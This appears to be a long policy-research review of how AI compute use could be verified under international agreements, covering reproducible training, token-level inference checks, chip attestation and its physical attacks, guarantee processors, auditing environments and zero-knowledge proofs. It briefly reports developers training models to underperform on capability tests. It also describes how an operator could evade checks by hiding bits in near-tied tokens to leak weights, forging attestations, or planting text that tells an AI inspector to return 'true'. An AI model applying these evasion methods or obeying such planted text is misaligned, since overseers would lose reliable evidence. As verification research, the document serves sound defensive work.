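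### Training that repeats exactly

Much of this would be easier if a rerun gave exactly the same weights. The verifier could then set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters this way on 48 H100s in about four weeks. Anyone can repeat any training step on a single Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same result to the last bit. The team had to fix the order of every sum, the order of the data, and the way chips combine their gradients to make this possible.

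The training ran 5.2 times slower than with optimised software on the full cluster, and 6.8 times slower on a single eight-chip server. No frontier developer would accept that voluntarily, though most of the slowdown presumably comes from requiring identical results across different makes of chip. A verifier that owns the same chips as the operator could drop that requirement.

Sampling can miss an altered step even when the verifier can repeat each step exactly. At 4.7 million tokens a step, the run took roughly 85,000 steps, so 3,200 random checks would have about a 4% chance of including a single altered step. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check individual steps until they have covered the whole run. That suits a public model, but for a secret one the verifier would have to do all the checking itself, which would take as much compute as training the model again.

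### Why honest answers differ

A model often gives different answers to the same question, even when its random choices are fixed. This complicates checks on inference, which otherwise looks easier to check than training because one answer takes seconds to reproduce and the weights don't change.

Chips round every sum to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The order differs between chip models and between software. It also varies over time on the same chip, because a server processes many customers' requests in a batch and divides up its sums according to the batch size.

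Tiny numerical differences between runs usually don't change the text a model produces. But when two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and all the text after that point may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and gave 80 different answers. A verifier that required identical text would often accuse honest operators.

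### Comparing answers token by token

Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by measuring how large each disagreement is. The verifier feeds the question and the operator's answer through the model in a single pass, rather than generating a new answer. This shows what the model would have chosen at every position, given the text up to that point, so one changed token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. The pass is also three to five times more efficient than generating text.

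Many inference programs choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total:

total for token *i* = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ,

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score, *g*ᵢ is the noise and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier that knows the seed can calculate the same totals. If its top token is the operator's token, the gap is zero. If not, the gap is the difference between the two totals. Rounding should produce only rare, small gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and sets its threshold from runs it knows to be honest.

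The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens for each set-up. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The main test was to spot a model whose weights had 4 bits each instead of 16, since an operator could cheat this way to free capacity for undeclared work. The method told the 4-bit and 16-bit versions apart almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). A subtler change, which stored the model's working memory of the conversation less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The researchers scored detection at false-alarm rates of up to 1%.

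Hardware made the biggest difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the honest runs used a mix of A100 and H200 chips, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the operator and verifier used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. So a verifier has good reason to buy the same equipment as the operator.

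A variant compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. It also stops an operator from running only a small model while declaring a large one, because producing the fingerprints takes a full pass through the large model. But the operator could write any text it liked and calculate matching fingerprints afterwards, so a match shows that the declared model processed the text but not that it generated it.

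### Messages hidden in the rounding

Rounding can make a rerun's output differ slightly from the original, so the checker has to tolerate small mismatches. A cheater can use this tolerance to hide a message. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the cheater can send the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1, then blame any mismatch on rounding.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much could leak this way. If the verifier would accept *n* different tokens at some position, the choice can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one for two. Adding this up over an answer gives an upper limit on the leak from any attack. The paper tests four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the possible leak to less than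 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, so smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because it is given as 1% in the paper's summary and 0.01% in its main text.

Rinberg and colleagues left open when suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found honest mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens across four models. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. When they raised an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous, nearly every series of 250 honest answers set it off. The same rule missed every attack by a cheater who didn't know the seed.

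Their own monitor keeps a running total of evidence, like the one Kimpson and colleagues used for a building's power. It counts how often an answer contains a mismatch with a wide gap and compares this with the rate in honest traffic. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, as long as the prompts, model and software are the same as during calibration. The monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

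An operator is harder to catch because it knows its own seeds and can restrict its message to places where tokens are nearly tied. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor detected none of these attacks within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, 0.03 bits per token. If the 8,000 customer-serving chips in the example each wrote 2,000 tokens a second, that rate would add up to about 490 kilobits a second, enough to leak a trillion-weight model in just over a year. A company might find that too slow to be useful, but the yes-or-no result of a secret experiment would fit into a few dozen tokens.

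### Inference that repeats exactly

If honest reruns never differed, there would be no tolerance to exploit. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab showed that this was possible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company traced most of the variation to the changing batch size. It then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A thousand runs then gave identical answers, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

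Repeatable modes can slow heavier workloads much more. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) replayed chats and long documents on four H100s and found that the repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels but stops the software from switching between them as the batch changes. It also reproduced the answers that models generate during reinforcement learning, which could let a verifier check that part of a training run, but not yet the whole run.

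The Chinese developer DeepSeek has built repeatability into a leading model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that give identical results in training and inference "with minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek did this to make debugging easier and training more consistent. That is encouraging for verification, because operators may have their own reasons to adopt the necessary software.

Speed is therefore no longer a strong objection to exact checks on inference. The remaining difficulty is that the verifier needs matching chips, software version and settings, all of which the operator has to declare in advance. Every update to the serving software would mean updating the auditing environment too.

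### Work that nobody recorded

Recomputation can only test work that is in the records. Suppose 3,000 of the 8,000 customer-serving chips are secretly training a model, and the operator leaves that job out of an otherwise truthful log. All 3,200 samples would pass, and so would 3 million. Evidence of the hidden job has to come from another source, such as a power meter, a memory challenge or a tap on the cables.

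Shavit's design avoids this problem by sampling chips instead of log entries, since the operator has to explain every weight hash that a chip has stored. If each chip stores one hash every ten days on average, a chip that had been training the secret model for 30 days would have a 95% chance of holding at least one that the declared work can't explain. With 3,000 such chips among 20,000, inspecting 20 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding one. But the operator keeps the chips in its own building for months at a time, and the scheme fails if the operator can switch off or alter the software that takes the snapshots.

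## Security features built into the chips

If a chip could prove which software it was running, the operator could not secretly alter the program that takes Shavit's snapshots. Data-centre chips already offer a basic form of this proof, called attestation. It lets an outsider confirm, for example, that a device is a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates (Aarne, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*).

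### How a chip proves what it is running

The manufacturer gives each chip its own pair of keys in the factory. The private key stays inside the chip, which uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. The manufacturer also signs the public key to certify that the chip is genuine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia fuses the chip's identity into the hardware, and that anyone who relies on it has to trust Nvidia's keys.

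When the chip starts, it first runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software and loads it only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the one after it. This chain of checks, known as secure boot, keeps out software that the manufacturer hasn't approved. But the manufacturer may have approved many versions, some with known security flaws, so the verifier also needs to know which version the chip loaded.

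The chip therefore hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running record, a step called measurement. If *m* is the record so far and *s* is the next piece of software, the new record is

*m*′ = *H*(*m*, *H*(*s*)),

where *H* is a hash function. Changing a piece, leaving it out or loading it in a different order gives a different final value. Malicious software can't erase its own entry, because the chip made the entry before the software started.

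As in a location check, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with its measurements and returns the result, called an attestation. The verifier confirms that the manufacturer issued the certificate, that the chip's key produced the signature, and that the random number is the one it just sent. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved values. If the operator in the earlier example had changed one line of the logging program on its 12,000 training chips, the measurements would not match the approved values.

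A match doesn't show where the chip is or that the approved software is free of flaws. It may not even show which machine the customer is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a customer verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A cheating operator might similarly have a compliant server supply the attestations while another machine did the work.

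### What confidential computing covers

Confidential computing protects a job while it runs by encrypting its data and preventing the machine's owner from reading or altering it. Cloud customers use it to hide their data from the cloud provider. A verifier could use it to run a checking program on the operator's chips without letting the operator interfere.

Nvidia has protected more of the system with each generation of chips. The H100 encrypted traffic between itself and the server's main processor, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that its memory and its direct links to other AI chips were unprotected. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both.

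Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slowed a server with eight Blackwell chips. The server's main processor used Intel's equivalent feature, TDX. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and tested the system's speed but not its security. Inference was about 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% slower with the standard settings. Training took 11% to 13% longer in two tests, and 24% longer in a third that used 8-bit numbers. At those rates, a training run that would otherwise take 90 days would take between 100 and 112 days.

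The slowdown could be greater for a run on thousands of chips, because confidential computing currently prevents network cards from moving data directly into and out of an AI chip's memory. Data sent between servers has to pass through the main processors of both servers instead. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, but the encrypted path from the main processor to each AI chip carried only about 10 gigabytes a second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry. They expect a new standard, TDISP, to allow direct transfers again once hardware and drivers support it.

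Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing across a full rack of 72 chips. The 12,000 training chips in the example would fill 167 such racks, which Nvidia connects with Ethernet. To make a claim about the whole run, the operator would have to combine attestations from every rack and protect the traffic between them. Aarne calls the existing technologies a patchwork and proposes extending them to the entire data centre, together with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. This would take further research and common standards, because a treaty can only require what has been precisely defined.

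Confidential computing can also hide a job from the verifier. Nvidia disables detailed profiling and some precise timers in this mode because they could leak secrets. A verifier that wanted such details would need its checking program to run inside the protected environment, alongside the job. An external power probe should still work, because Asad and Grunseid found that the protection did not increase the chips' power draw and sometimes reduced it slightly.

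### Attacks on the protection

The operator keeps the servers in its own building, so the chips' security features have to withstand attacks by someone who can open the servers. Researchers have shown since 2025 that these features often fail against such attacks.

In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on servers with current Intel and AMD processors. It required physical access and, according to The Hacker News (2025), equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack exposed protected data, and in some cases the researchers extracted the secret keys used to sign attestations, even from fully updated machines. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could use such keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing as well, and run AI work without protection. A verifier checking that work would receive a false attestation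 with a valid signature.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier and affected an older generation of Intel servers. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a more damaging attack that uses $159 worth of parts. The team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, could tamper with protected memory on both Intel and AMD systems. On Intel systems, they could also forge an attestation, so that a system with a backdoor passed as a trusted one. The price excludes labour and research costs, but the team has published the design. An attacker needs only one brief visit to the server. The researchers say a rogue technician, tampering during delivery or legal compulsion could provide that access. An operator that wanted to cheat could send its own staff.

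The chipmakers do not promise protection against these physical attacks. Intel (2025) considers them out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, for the same reason. Researchers who build on the technology often exclude physical attacks too. PAL*M (2026), a system for attesting the properties of AI models on Intel and Nvidia hardware, does not cover them, including swapped GPUs. Assuming that nobody will physically attack the servers may be reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company, which would lose business if its staff did so, but it is a poor assumption for a treaty, where the owner of the servers is the party under suspicion.

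Guarding the servers would help, but occasional inspections might not be enough, because an inspector might find a device attached to a server but would find no trace of a stolen key. Guards also can't stop attacks that need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's system that lets whoever controls the host computer read and change protected data or forge attestations.

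All these attacks targeted the server's main processor rather than the AI chip. Nvidia's protection depends on both, so one weak part was enough.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware designed for this purpose from the start. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, consists of a second processor beside the AI chip and a tamper-proof enclosure around both. The enclosure also contains the AI chip's memory, so an attacker would have to break into it before attempting the kind of physical attack that defeated confidential computing.

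The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in or out, as well as some of the chip's internal state. It can also encrypt outgoing data and sign statements about the chip's work. A statement about an hour of training might give the hashes of the weights at the start and end, and the number of operations in between.

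Guarantee processors can exchange such receipts securely and combine them into a statement about a whole job. In the example, 12,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The operator could prove that the run stayed below 5 × 10²⁵ without revealing the exact number, the model's design or the data. Petrie and colleagues also suggest proving a model's score on a capability test without showing anyone the model. They accept that this is of limited use if the developer has deliberately trained the model to do badly, and that detecting such training while preserving privacy is very difficult.

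The software on the guarantee processor would be open source, so both sides could examine it. They could then agree on a set of rules, load them onto the devices and use attestation to confirm that every device was running them. Permission to change the rules could rest with the owner alone or require approval from every state in a group.

If someone tampers with the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the chip's secrets, including the key that signs the receipts. The circuit could also be designed to destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely.

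They are confident that some version of the design is feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all the AI chip's traffic through it would slow the chip.

A cheaper option is to use the counters already in H100s, which record operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and software can access them, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them the weakest option against a determined cheater. It recommends the counters for near-term domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for more demanding uses.

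### Reporting and enforcement

A flexHEG that only reports leaves the response to people. If the operator trains a forbidden model, the chip still runs the job, and the operator must either hand over receipts that show the violation or explain why it is withholding them. A flexHEG that also enforces rules can stop the job itself. Petrie and colleagues describe devices that would stop training once a model passed a set level of ability, or that would run large jobs only with a valid licence. O’Gara and colleagues also discuss licences for AI chips, for cases where the risks warrant them or the buyer is less trusted.

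The case for enforcement is that reporting deters only those who fear the consequences. Petrie and colleagues give the examples of terrorists, who may not care about punishment, and powerful states, which may be able to resist it.

Enforcement also requires much more secure hardware than reporting does. For reporting, the enclosure only has to show whether someone has opened it. The verifier can inspect a sample, and if the operator has opened 1% of its enclosures, 300 random inspections have a 95% chance of finding at least one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for this standard, which resembles the IAEA's seals and inspections, rather than requiring an enclosure that nobody can defeat. But if a chip's limits are meant to stop a terrorist group, finding the opened enclosure a month later is too late.

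*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them instead of one. Each block would separately check for an up-to-date authorisation and, if it found none, disable an essential part of the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

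The more reliably a chip stops working without authorisation, the more power the issuer of authorisations has. In one version of the flexHEG design, the chip stops working unless it receives a software update at regular intervals, such as every three months. If the United States and China both had to approve each update, either could halt every such chip in both countries within three months by withholding approval. If only the manufacturer's government had to approve, it could halt its rival's chips and keep its own running. If chips did require such authorisation, China's regulator would have much better grounds for its 2025 accusation that Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely.

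Petrie and colleagues make enforcement optional and propose that some kinds of work remain permitted regardless of later rules. This would limit the damage, but a buyer would still have to trust that the hardware could not be shut down some other way. CSIS warns that even requirements as narrow as those in the Chip Security Act could erode foreign buyers' trust in American technology if lawmakers are not careful. A device that only reports is easier to accept because, if one side refuses to renew its approval, the other can no longer prove what its chips are doing but can still use them.

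### Trusting the manufacturer

Whether a chip's reports about itself can be trusted depends on how it was made. A manufacturer could keep copies of the chip's private keys, or certify fake devices as genuine. Someone at the design firm or factory could add a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, that leaks secrets or signs false statements on command. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of Trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture, before a buyer can inspect the chip.

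If China operates flexHEGs designed by an American company, it may suspect that they send its secrets to the US government. If China makes the chips instead, the United States may suspect that they sign any claim the Chinese government wants. Open-source designs help only if the finished chip matches the design, which is very hard to confirm. In one demonstration, researchers hid a Trojan by changing the impurities in the silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout. The Trojan was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

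*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences from design through manufacture and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends combining several and applying the strictest checks to the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm. Neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing factory data confidentially could help with the industry's secrecy. Guarantee processors would be obvious candidates for the strictest checks, which would then cover far fewer designs than if they applied to every component. But the proposal would require companies and governments to open some of their most closely guarded factories to outsiders.

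### Shared chips or separate ones

Supporters of built-in features think the effort is worthwhile because outside sensors can't offer the same precision. A guarantee processor could show how much computation a training run used and whether the model had passed a required test, while a power probe can only indicate that a chip appears to be training. The think tank IFP argues that such proofs would let the United States export chips widely while keeping detailed assurances about their use. Built-in features would also scale well, because once the hardware is in every chip, a new check needs only a software update, whereas new sensors have to be installed in each data centre separately.

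Supporters can also point out that AI companies already want better protection for their models, which is why chipmakers developed confidential computing. Petrie and colleagues expect this commercial demand, together with US export controls, to provide much of the motivation for developing the key components of flexHEGs.

In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya doubts that rivals will come to trust the same chip in time. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades, without success, to build electronics that both sides could trust. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* goes further and treats any processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made it domestically.

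Cankaya proposes that each side use its own devices and check the other's inputs and outputs. The network-tap design by Cankaya and colleagues does this with optical splitters. A verifier would still need fast AI chips to rerun the operator's work, but a simpler device that the verifier trusts could control those chips and compare the results.

Cankaya's approach could be deployed sooner than mechanisms built into chips. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that built-in mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If leading chip companies started now, the mechanisms would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *The Closing Window* (2026) supports chip monitoring but acknowledges that the technology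 has to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

Separate devices also have drawbacks, because the verifier has to infer what the chips did from taps and reruns, and the building needs guards or cameras at all times. Built-in features may not remove the need for guards or cameras. *The Closing Window* proposes combining such features with inspectors or tamper-proof cameras to make sure that nobody physically modifies the chips.

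The dispute matters most for agreements between rival states. A domestic regulator can usually accept the manufacturer's keys, and it can punish a company that attacks its own servers. Rival states could still use attestations as a supplement, checking each one against the taps and the reruns as they would any other claim by the operator. An operator with a stolen signing key would then have to make its forged attestations agree with records from devices it doesn't control.

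## Protecting the secrets of the party being checked

Checking an attestation by rerunning the computation requires giving a computer the operator's model weights, its code and its customers' questions. The detail needed to determine whether the operator is complying often makes the evidence worth stealing.

### What each kind of evidence gives away

Some checks need much less sensitive evidence than others.

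| Evidence | What it shows the verifier | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location replies | Whether a chip is near its registered address | Where a state keeps its chips, including military ones |
| Chip telemetry and current | Whether a chip is training | The size of the model and how busy the operator's services are |
| A building's power draw | Whether a large training run is under way | When the run started, how long each step takes and when it stalled |
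| Attestations | Which software a chip is running | Software versions with known security flaws |
| Copies of network traffic | What entered and left the data centre | Customers' questions and the model's answers |
| Training transcripts | Whether a run happened as declared | The weights, the training data and the training methods |

Security researchers have long extracted secrets from physical traces such as power readings, which are known as side channels. In 2019 a team led by Lejla Batina recorded the electromagnetic signals of microcontrollers running small neural networks, and recovered the weights and the number of layers and neurons in each network. Recovering weights from an H100's power cable would be far harder, because the chip does thousands of operations at once. Coarser facts are easier to get. Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute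 verification*, describes an AI inspector by Hausenloy and Li that judged a model's size from ordinary telemetry.

Encrypted traffic can still reveal the text it carries. Many AI services sent each token of an answer in its own packet, so the length of the packet showed the length of the token. In 2024 a team at Ben-Gurion University had a language model guess the words from the packet lengths alone. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and inferred the topic of 55%.

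Records from inside the model carry similar risks. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and which experts it chooses depends on the text. A log of these choices could help a rerun match the original run exactly, but it would also contain information about what the customer wrote.

### Agreeing in advance who learns what

Under an approach called structured transparency, the parties decide beforehand who may learn which facts and for what purpose, then build a system that releases nothing else. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and others divided the idea into five requirements in 2020. Applied to a data centre, they are roughly these:

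- Input privacy: the verifier never sees the records that go into the check.
- Output privacy: the verifier cannot work back from the answer to the records.
- Input verification: the verifier can tell that the records are genuine.
- Output verification: the verifier can tell that the answer came from the agreed calculation.
- Flow governance: neither side can change the arrangement alone.

Hashes taken by a network tap provide much of what input verification needs. Output privacy is easy to overlook, but even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if there are enough of them. Thirty are enough to pick out one number from a billion (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion). A verifier that could ask any question could work out a secret training setting bit by bit, so the two sides have to agree on the questions as well as the form of the answers.

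### The nuclear inspectors' information barrier

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. They can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is an instrument that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows only pass or fail. Cankaya describes two examples, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom hardware to perform one specific operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

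The warhead's owner fears that such an instrument will secretly store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector fears that it will approve a box with no warhead in it. Both therefore have to understand every part of it, which is feasible only for very simple electronics. Researchers at Princeton built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with a few thousand transistors, compared with an H100's 80 billion. The processor is also so old that its designers are very unlikely to have built in a way to sabotage warhead inspections.

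An AI audit can't be that simple, because it may have to rerun a large language model. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side bring its own processors.

### Inside the auditing environment

The auditing environment sits inside the operator's data centre, cut off from every other network, so that confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. It contains at least three small clusters, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Their hardware and software come from different suppliers, which makes it less likely that one flaw affects them all.

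Suppose the verifier wants to check an answer that one of the operator's 8,000 customer-serving chips produced in March.

1. The verifier sends in the hash it has chosen over a one-way fibre. The sending device has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving device has a receiver but no laser. The operator watches the fibre through optical splitters for any light travelling the wrong way.
2. The operator supplies the records behind the hash and the details needed for an exact rerun, such as the weights, the chip model, the software versions and the batch size. Splitters give every cluster the same data.
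3. Each cluster hashes the records and compares the result with the commitment.
4. Each cluster reruns the work. The simple device that controls its fast AI chips withholds the answer the operator claimed, because a corrupted chip that knew this answer could just repeat it.
5. Each cluster applies the agreed rules, for instance whether the model is on an approved list.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts. Nothing leaves unless they agree.
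7. The result leaves through a forwarding device that the operator controls and the verifier checks, like the timing device on the network tap. It also converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself.

If the check finds no problem, the verifier receives only the hashes it asked about. If it finds one, the result can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. An operator that can't produce matching records fails outright, but a rerun that gives a different result leads to an investigation, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

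Step 5 is harder when the rules concern what the model was used for. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the records. He cites a system whose inspector can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer carries at most 2 bits of information. But an operator could plant text in the records that tells the inspector to return "true", and could test this text beforehand on its own copy of the inspector.

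### How the environment could leak

The verifier's own cluster has access to the operator's unencrypted secrets and can leak information about them by deliberately giving a wrong verdict. The clusters then disagree and no result comes out, which the verifier notices. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and proposes an agreed limit on faults.

The leak can be larger if the verifier sees which audits failed. There are about 3 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five audits out of 3,200, so the pattern of five faults can carry about 51 bits, enough to spell a ten-letter word. If the environment reported only the total number of faults, between zero and five, that number would carry less than 3 bits.

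Small leaks matter more from the auditing environment than from the operator's servers. A verifier can tolerate small leaks from the servers, because hiding useful amounts of AI work takes a fair amount of covert bandwidth. But a few bits leaked from the auditing environment may be enough to answer a question about a military project, which the operator can't accept. The environment might fill only three racks, which makes strict guarding practical, but every monitored data centre would need its own. If data centres shared an environment, there would be fewer places to guard, but the operator would have to send its secrets out of the building.

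A state can also use monitoring equipment to spy. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. A state that remembers this will not accept a rival's devices in its data centres on trust.

Cankaya considers three ways a verifier could spy. It could hide data in the fibre that carries the hashes, which splitters and the operator's forwarding device are meant to prevent. It could send data out through a physical side channel, which enclosures, filters and jamming are meant to block. It could also recruit inspectors or guards, so the operator could insist on inspection teams from different backgrounds who watch each other. The design has not been built, so nobody knows how well these defences would work against a state's engineers.

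### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator would prove mathematically that it did the declared work, and the verifier would check the proof without any of its devices handling the operator's secrets. This would remove the need for an auditing environment. Cankaya treats it as the fallback for now and would switch to it if the technology matures.

The operator proves a statement of the form

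*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *C* is the model's calculation, *x* is the question, *y* is the answer and *w* stands for the weights and all the intermediate results. The verifier knows *C*, *x* and *y* and holds a commitment to the weights. A sound proof convinces the verifier that the committed weights produced the answer, and a zero-knowledge one tells it nothing else about *w*.

The proof works by turning a claim about billions of numbers into a claim about a few. The software writes the calculation as equations between polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the verifier picks one of *p* possible points at random, a false equation therefore passes with a probability of at most

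*d* / *p*.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities and puts the overall error at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, so a cheating operator can't rely on luck. Zero-knowledge systems also mix in random numbers so that the values they reveal don't disclose the weights.

The usual systems still leave the model's architecture public, including the number of layers, because it determines the equations. A developer may consider the architecture a valuable secret. Cankaya cites a method that hides it and reveals only the model's approximate scale, but the method works for an older type of network used mainly for images.

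Another obstacle is that proof systems work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips work with rounded fractions. The usual solution is to convert the model to whole numbers, which changes it slightly. Solberg's converted version of a model with 32 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof applies to the converted model, so an operator that wants to prove exactly how it produced customers' answers has to serve them that version. A proof could in principle reproduce the chip's own rounding, but Cankaya regards this as an unsolved problem.

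### What the proofs cost

Producing a proof takes much more computation than the work it covers. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days at this rate. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but once the answer exists, proving a single pass over the whole text can cover every position.

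As with reruns, the verifier only needs to check a random sample of answers. One GPU makes about 108 proofs a day (86,400 ÷ 803), so 100 GPUs make nearly 11,000. If they all pass, the sampling rule gives 95% confidence that the share of false records is below

3 ÷ 10,760 ≈ 0.028%.

In a fleet of 200,000 chips, the 100 GPUs would be 0.05%, and the undetected share would equal the work of about 56 chips. Cankaya concludes that proofs may already take little enough compute for this purpose. Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, but zkLLM's proving time grew only with about the square root of model size. If that continued, a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same result.

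The published time may be too short. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran a public version of zkLLM, which took about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers, 1.9 times the reported figure. At that speed, 100 GPUs could rule out only a false share above 0.053%.

Newer systems are much faster. On 2 November 2026, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The company suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements". *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, for a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Each proof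 is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on ordinary processors.

Solberg's system, also from November 2026, proved a 4,096-token sequence from the 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU.

| System | Parameters | Tokens per proof | GPU time per proof | Proofs a day on 100 GPUs | False share ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | 10,800 | 0.028% |
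| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 93,000 | 0.0032% |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (17 billion active) | 1,024 | 9.3 seconds | 930,000 | 0.00032% |

The systems ran on different GPUs, and their proofs cover different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but less strictly, and can't detect whether an operator cut the answer short. Sable checks every token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops.

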